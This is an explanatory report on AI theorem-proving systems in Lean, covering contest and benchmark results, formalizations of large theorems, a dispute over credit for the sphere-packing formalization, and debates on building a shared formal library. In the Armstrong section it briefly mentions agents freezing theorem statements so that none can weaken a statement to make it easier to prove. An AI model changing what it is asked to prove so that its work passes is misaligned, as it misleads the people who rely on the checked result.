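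Google's system LEAP uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model without special training for Lean. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe how it works:

1. The model writes an ordinary proof, translates it into Lean and revises it using the compiler's errors.
2. If this fails, it splits the goal into lemmas and proves the goal on the assumption that they hold.
3. A language model reviews the split and rejects it if the lemmas are no easier than the goal.
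4. The system stores the lemmas in a shared graph, so that other attempts can reuse them.

Gemini alone solved none of the twelve problems, even with 128 attempts at each. With LEAP, it solved all twelve in at most two runs. Google also gave Aristotle two runs, and it solved nine. Kung and colleagues put the total time at 822 minutes for LEAP and 2,682 for AxiomProver, but the AxiomProver figure comes from Axiom's puzzling list.

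Problem A5 was the hardest for the AI systems. The task is to find which pattern of ups and downs occurs in the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, only 1, 2, 3 goes up twice, while 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 both go up and then down. In general, the most common patterns are those that alternate between up and down. Axiom's mathematicians found a natural argument that fits in a few paragraphs, and AxiomProver used the same idea, but its Lean proof is 2,054 lines long. Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aristotle failed to solve A5. The Numina team, which runs Claude with extra tools, solved the other eleven problems with its standard setup but designed a special workflow with a $1,000 budget for A5. GPT-5.2 solved A5 in Meta's simple loop for $81.52.

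LEAP failed on A5 in eight runs when Google removed the review step. In one case it unfolded a definition, folded it back and arrived at a lemma identical to the original goal. But the same Gemini model solved all twelve problems in Meta's loop, which has no review step, for about $7 each. The review probably fixes a weakness in how LEAP splits goals, and A5 itself may not require it. The comparison is not exact, because Meta and Google may have used different Lean statements.

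| Contest | System | Solved | Lean statements by | Time or cost | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 | People, by hand | Minutes to 3 days each | Lean and mathematicians |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | 5 of 6 | Harmonic | Not reported | Lean, separate geometry solver |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | 5 of 6, one late | Human experts | Official window for four | Lean, separate geometry solver |
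| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 5 of 6 | None | Official limit | IMO graders |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's model | 5 of 6 | None | Official limit | Three former medalists |
| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 6 of 6 | None | Not reported | IMO process, according to RedNote |
| IMO 2026 | AxiomProver | 6 of 6 | Axiom | Not reported | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | 6 of 6 | Axiom | About $8 each | Lean |
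| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 12 of 12, four late | Not stated | Exam time for eight | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 | Not stated | 9 hours, up to 40 chip-days each | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | LEAP | 12 of 12 | Not stated | 822 minutes in total | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | GPT-5.2 in h1 | 12 of 12 | Numina | $565 in total | Lean |

Joseph Myers argues in the forum thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, started by Zhao (2026), that new contests can still be informative when every system is likely to get full marks, because people can compare the machine's approach with the students'. He would prefer many independent attempts per problem, to show how often a system finds each approach. AxiomProver, for instance, used a clumsy power series calculation to solve A6, which had defeated nearly all of Axiom's own mathematicians.

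### Benchmarks

Jesse Han of Math Inc. co-authored miniF2F, a benchmark of formal statements of problems from Olympiads and easier school contests. Current models solve nearly all of it, so Moalla and colleagues leave it out.

AI systems also quickly solved PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from past Putnam exams. Aleph Prover, from the start-up Logical Intelligence, had solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the set by the end of November 2025. It had solved 668 of 672 by early January and all of them by August 2026, at about $74 per problem. GPT-5.5, running in Meta's loop, solved 670 with a single run each. With extra attempts at the last two, it solved all 672 for an estimated $17.86 per problem, including failed attempts.

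The top scores are now so close that the systems differ mainly in how much computing time and money they use per problem. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, AlphaProof had solved 56% of the problems with about 500 days per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and ByteDance's system solved 88% with about 10 days on an H20 chip. In Meta's loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, solved 89% for about $1.08 per problem. Old Putnam solutions are also public, and nobody outside the laboratories can tell how many were in the models' training data.

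Benchmarks also contain faulty statements, and PutnamBench has had some. ByteDance found so many in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, that it lists its score there only for reference. Meta's loop disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture in DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection because the statement lacked a hypothesis. An error can also make a problem too easy, in which case solving it still adds a point to the score.

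Google built Lean-IMO-Bench as a harder test. It has 60 Olympiad-style problems, and Lean experts wrote and checked the statements by hand. LEAP solved 70% and Aristotle 48%. Most of the gap came from the 30 advanced problems, where LEAP solved 17 and Aristotle only 6. On the 30 basic ones, LEAP solved 25 and Aristotle 23. Both systems failed nearly all the geometry problems, so geometry doesn't explain the gap. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can beat a specialized prover, though Google built both the test and LEAP. The score may also understate Aristotle's ability, because it comes from two ordinary runs, while at the Olympiad Harmonic ran many copies in parallel and retrained the model between attempts.

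Other benchmarks still leave some room for improvement. FATE-X contains 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33 of them in December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 in Meta's loop in 2026. Verina is closer to what the start-ups' investors want, as it requires a program, a specification and a Lean proof that the program meets the specification. A high Putnam score is weak evidence that a system can do that kind of work, because writing the specification is often the hard part.

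### Open problems

Many of the claims about open problems concern questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website listed 1,105 of them in October 2025 and marked 685 as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Sawhney and Sellke, 2025). A problem can be marked open just because nobody has told the site about a solution. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. A formal proof shows that a statement is true, but it can't show that the result is new or that anyone had tried hard to prove it.

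ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists fifteen Erdős problems that the system solved and calls them relatively simple. The list leaves out problems for which the system proved only a trivial version because the formal statement was faulty.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with Gemini, solved nine open Erdős problems. Kung and colleagues later ran LEAP on the same nine, and it proved them all without reference proofs or web search. But they chose these problems because Nexus had already solved them, so the result doesn't show how often LEAP would solve an open problem picked at random.

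Meta's experiment gives a better idea of how often such systems succeed. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures and settled eight, or about 3%. One concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), which is the smallest n such that, however you color the numbers from 1 to n red or blue, k equally spaced numbers have the same color. The system proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k. The success rate is low, but these are research questions, and the system needed no mathematician to guide it.

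The extra components in Nexus seem to help only occasionally. On five of the Erdős problems, a single attempt by the full system succeeded 76% of the time, at an average of $317 per success. Meta's loop used the same Gemini model and succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121. On a sixth, problem 125, Nexus found a proof, while Lean timed out on all sixteen of Meta's attempts.

People contributed more to some of the start-ups' results. In January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of an Erdős problem from an argument by GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. Aristotle found the first proofs in *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* by itself, but one of the two authors who ran it works at Harmonic. AxiomProver worked more independently on partially regular primes, although mathematicians chose the question. Nobody can rank the systems from such cases, because the companies don't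 publish a list of the problems on which their systems failed. The community's wiki of AI work on Erdős problems doesn't provide a basis for ranking them either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the wiki an "observational register of heterogeneous activity".

### Why Math Inc. is hard to rank

Math Inc. has no headline Olympiad or Putnam score for Gauss. It maintains FormalQualBench, a benchmark of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, with a limit of four hours per theorem. In the company's own test, Open Gauss solved eight of the theorems and Claude Code alone solved four, both using Claude Opus 4.6.

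Most of Open Gauss's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. When Moalla and colleagues reran Claude Code with a setting that keeps it working toward a goal, it solved seven problems. Their own loop with Opus 4.6 solved eight in the best of four runs, the same number as Open Gauss. A newer model made a bigger difference than the workflow did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same loop solved eleven within the time limit and fourteen without it.

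These scores are weak evidence about Gauss, which is a separate system. The problems also start from a finished Lean statement, whereas Math Inc.'s main claims are about formalizing whole papers. Moalla and colleagues express the same reservation about their comparisons with Open Gauss, AxiomProver and Aleph Prover. Their loop works on a single file and can't yet manage a project the size of Fermat's Last Theorem.

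## How do the large formalizations compare, and can others use them?

Math Inc. has no contest score for Gauss, so its reputation rests on its formalizations. These grew from about 25,000 lines of Lean in September 2025 to about 200,000 in February 2026. Later that year Anthropic and Axiom published formalizations of more than ten million lines each. Mathematicians already knew all the results in this table.

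| Result | System | Lines of Lean | Time | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Gauss | 25,000 | About 3 weeks | Blueprint, corrections, review |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Gauss | 60,000, starting from 20,000 | 5 days | Blueprint, definitions, many proofs |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Gauss | About 120,000 | 2 weeks | The published paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Internal Claude model | 13 million | 11 days | Statement, occasional instructions |
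| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom's agents | 43.1 million | 24 days | Initial blueprint, direction |
| Stacks Project | Axiom's agents | 16 million | Not reported | A 7,500-page reference work |

### What Gauss did for sphere packing

Math, Inc. says Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs in the strong prime number theorem formalization, while people provided scaffolding and reviewed key lemmas. The division of labor is easier to trace in the sphere packing formalization.

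The density of a packing is the share of space that its spheres fill. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no packing in eight dimensions is denser than one called E8, whose density is π⁴/384, or about 25%. She later won a Fields Medal for this work. In Lean the theorem reads:

```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The hard part is to show that no other packing does better. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had found a method for this in 2003. Take a well-behaved function f that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can have a density above

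```
f(0) / f̂(0) · (volume of a ball of radius 1/2)
```

In eight dimensions that ball has volume π⁴/6144. A function with f(0)/f̂(0) = 16 therefore gives exactly π⁴/384, and Viazovska found one.

Sidharth Hariharan, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, led the formalization with Viazovska. Before Gauss took over, their team had defined packings and densities in Lean, stated the theorem, and constructed Viazovska's function. They had also proved much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions from which she built it, but not how the two main parts of her function behave under the Fourier transform. Gauss proved this and the other missing steps. Hariharan and colleagues report that the code grew from 20,000 lines to 80,000 before a clean-up cut it to 60,000. According to Math, Inc., the team had expected the work Gauss did to take six more months with existing tools.

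For dimension 24, Gauss worked from the published paper alone, but it already had the team's Lean definitions of a packing and its density, which work in any dimension.

### Formalizations with millions of lines

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed very little human input. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), or around 460 for each line of the finished proof. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me records which theorems depend on which and lets agents search plain-language descriptions of the statements. Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic, occasionally told the agents what to do next.

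Asher reports that the result takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine with over 150 gigabytes of memory, plus 15 hours for the comparator's check. The code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it is only about five times the length.

Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math, translating it into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many typographical errors and missing hypotheses. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument and proved the theorem another way, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. These findings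 are useful to group theorists even if they never read the Lean code.

Another group had already formalized major parts of the classification. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a Lean development that includes the Feit–Thompson theorem, one of the first big steps in the proof. The two projects now overlap, which is common in this field and wastes a lot of work.

The Stacks Project is a reference work on algebraic geometry that hundreds of mathematicians have written since 2005. Axiom's version links each Lean declaration to the permanent tag of the corresponding passage, so readers can look up the original. Axiom has also formalized the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246.

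### Why line counts are a poor measure

The classification takes about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of the original, and the Stacks Project about 2,100. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about 100,000 lines per page of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof. Wiles relied on decades of earlier work, and Claude had to formalize whatever part of it was missing from Mathlib. The line count therefore depends heavily on what Mathlib already contains.

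OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is an even clearer case. Asher reports that one Lean version assumes two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, and is about 33,000 lines long. The version that also proves those results is 1.2 million lines long.

Careless writing also adds lines. Gauss's sphere packing code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss itself cut it to about 200,000. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. A human would usually turn a repeated argument into one general lemma, which would shorten the code and could be reused in the next project.

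### The sphere packing dispute

Hariharan and Viazovska started their project in March 2024 and opened it to volunteers in the summer of 2025. Math Inc. then offered to collaborate, and Hariharan was enthusiastic, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). The company formalized some smaller parts and shared them with the team, but then the messages stopped. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team did not know whether Math Inc. was still working on the project. In February 2026 they learned that Gauss had finished the proof. They had spent two years on the project and had planned to give part of it to a student for an undergraduate thesis.

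Poiroux replied that Math Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later used the dimension 8 proof as a test, and the complete result surprised the company too. Poiroux admitted that "we didn't fully consider the consequences" and understood why outsiders might suspect deliberate secrecy.

Relations seemed to improve after that. In March, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon wrote in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* that the company had chosen to work in secret, and quoted another mathematician who called this "drive-by proving". But Math Inc. had cooperated on giving credit and promised to help revise the code, and Avigad called the community cautiously optimistic. Poiroux and the team also co-wrote the paper on dimension 8.

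By October Avigad was much harsher. He and colleagues, including Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, wrote that Math Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project and, apart from demonstrating the technology, had "contributed nothing to mathematics". They said the team found that cleaning up the dimension 8 code was more trouble than it was worth, so it threw the code away and redid the work properly, with plenty of help from AI.

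Math Inc. does not appear to have replied publicly to this charge. "Hijack" implies an intention that Poiroux denies, and nobody outside the company can settle what was intended. The complaint about the code has better support. The joint paper had already reported that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Seewoo Lee, a member of the team, still described the project as ongoing in September, seven months after Gauss finished (*(auto)formalization, but why*, 2026). The five-day proof therefore probably saved the team much less than the six months they had expected.

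They disagreed about what counts as finished. In slides for an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Hariharan (2026) distinguishes verifying a theorem from "canonising" it, which seems to mean turning a checked proof into a lasting part of the shared library. Math Inc. had verified the theorem.

### Can outsiders build on the code?

A well-made formalization can be easy to update when the mathematics improves, as an example from Lee shows. Terence Tao and others formalized a theorem about sets with a lot of additive structure, with a bound of 2K¹². A mathematician named Liao later lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing a constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. Updating the formal proof to include this improvement was apparently quite easy too, because Lean shows exactly which steps a change breaks.

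The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is less promising for reuse. In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard called such AI-written code "robust enough to be built upon". But he also co-signed the October post predicting that this code will probably have little ongoing value. Both views can be true if the layers of the proof support one another but don't suit other projects. Asher found that the code proves many prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. Buzzard is continuing a separate, human-led formalization of a more modern proof.

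Axiom Math makes a stronger claim for the Stacks Project, calling it the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. It contrasts this with the classification, which is organized around a single theorem. But the two most detailed reports from outside users concern the classification. Both come from projects that used it to formalize monstrous moonshine, a link between number theory and the Monster, the largest of the sporadic groups. For example, 196,884 is a coefficient of the j-function in number theory, and it is one more than 196,883, a dimension that comes from the Monster.

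Popov and Rastelli (2026), in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*, constructed the mathematical object that connects the two sides. To show that its symmetry group is the Monster, they needed a theorem from Axiom's library. They first copied Axiom's definitions into their own library, but the theorem did not apply to the copies. The same thing happens in this tiny example:

```
structure PointA where
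  x : ℕ

structure PointB where
  x : ℕ
```

Both structures contain one natural number, but Lean treats them as different types. A theorem about every `PointA` does not apply to a `PointB`.

Popov and Rastelli solved the problem by rebuilding the relevant definitions on Axiom's originals. They then imported Axiom's library unmodified. The library has about 200,000 files, and this one theorem requires building about 20,000 modules, so they put the connection in a separate package that most of their users don't need to download.

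*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) connects an earlier version of Popov and Rastelli's library to Axiom's. The libraries used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu first had to update the older one. They also used different coordinates for a key object, the Griess algebra, so Guu had to construct a translation between the two coordinate systems and prove that it preserved the algebra's structure. The project now relies on a fixed copy of the older library, and it is not clear who will maintain it.

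Guu is even more worried about "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions that nobody has checked. Suppose a library defines `IsPrime` to mean a prime greater than 3. A theorem that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6 would be correct, but a user who reads the name in the ordinary way will wrongly apply it to 2 and 3. After an outside reviewer's report, Popov and Rastelli found a related problem in their own library and flagged 97 declarations that can never be applied because their hypotheses are impossible, though none was a main result.

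These reports support a modest version of Axiom's claim. Within weeks of the classification library's release, outsiders used it to prove a result that Axiom had not. But the work required specialists, and they reused results about one group rather than the classification itself. Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of using the Stacks library.

### New theorems

A formal check is much more useful when nobody knows whether the theorem is true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have a solution that blows up in finite time under a smooth outside force. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct, largely because it came with a Lean formalization.

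Checking the proof in Lean could not settle who deserved credit for it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem as OpenAI. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution followed a similar method, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had influenced it.

Alpöge, working with Claude, then produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function and through them the distribution of the primes. He posted a four-page paper on November 20, 2026, with about 17 million lines of Lean. Attempts to get a readable proof from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. Experts could check the proof before anyone understood it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon each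 compiled the Lean proof that day, and Sutherland repeated this with a variant of Lean. The comparator, which can use only one processor, was still running when the magazine reported this.

Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, said the object of mathematics is "really the question 'why?'" and objected that the proof does not answer it. Radziwill also found "nonsensical statements" in the short paper. This is a serious criticism of the proof as an explanation, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

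Understanding can also come later, from other people. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which proposes a proof, produced without AI, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists were still checking it, and Lean users began to discuss formalizing it. For Navier–Stokes, three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's construction can't be improved to use an analytic force, which must meet a stricter condition than a smooth one.

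### Armstrong's 48-hour formalizations

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, formalized that follow-up paper in a day or two. It was one of several such projects within about three weeks. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists these among others:

- The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a classic result on Navier–Stokes, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.
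- Two further theorems on when solutions stay smooth took about 48 hours and 208,000 lines.
- A 145-page paper that Armstrong wrote with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines.

Armstrong did this with general-purpose models on $200-a-month subscriptions. Claude Opus 5.5 manages the project, while cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna write most of the Lean. Luna gets about 80% of its share right, and stronger models repair the rest. The agents write the most important statements first and freeze them, so no agent can later make a theorem easier by changing its statement.

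This is strong evidence that specialist companies no longer have much of an advantage in formalizing a single paper. In February Gauss needed two weeks for one, and it made international news. A beginner would not do quite as well as Armstrong, who is an expert on these theorems, had been formalizing since at least the spring, and runs the agents on a server with many processors. But there is other evidence that the specialists' advantage has shrunk. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

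Specialists might still do better on very large projects, such as Axiom's classification. But they have competition even there, since Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem with a general-purpose model.

### Should someone formalize all of mathematics?

Jared Duker Lichtman of Math Inc. compares the Mathematics Autoformalization Project to the Human Genome Project and wants universities, AI laboratories, philanthropists and governments to coordinate it. Asher, who supports the plan, wants one library that defines each concept and proves each result only once. The projects on Fermat, sphere packing and unit distances have each rebuilt background theory in incompatible forms. Asher also wants the library to be independent of any single company, which would include Math Inc.

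The library Lichtman estimates at 10 billion lines would be about 770 times as long as the Fermat proof. If build time grew in proportion, the library would take nearly six months to build on the same machine, and the comparator would need about 16 months. Asher therefore calls for distributed builds and parallel checking, which Lean does not yet have.

Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all of mathematics in formal form, and they think most of it could be done within three years. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarizes their conditions. Among other things, a library should:

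- build on human-managed libraries, especially Mathlib;
- prove general theorems and avoid duplicates;
- review additions in public;
- stay compatible with every version of Lean and Mathlib;
- refuse bad code instead of accepting it to fix later.

They also propose a non-profit platform where mathematicians control the tools. They would allow AI systems to write the code and do at least some of the reviewing. One project they want to support, Tau Ceti, is a library that AI systems write and other AI systems review.

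Their most debatable claim is that a poor formalization is worse than none. They fear that it will discourage people from doing the work well, since formalizing a theorem again attracts less credit. The evidence so far is mixed. Hariharan's team and Buzzard both carried on after an AI had finished first, but they had already invested years in their projects, and a student choosing a thesis topic might well decide differently.

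Guu expects maintainers to be the bottleneck, since every update can change what a definition means and somebody has to notice the change. Armstrong's agents can produce 400,000 lines in two days, but a library also needs people to maintain those lines through several later versions of Lean.
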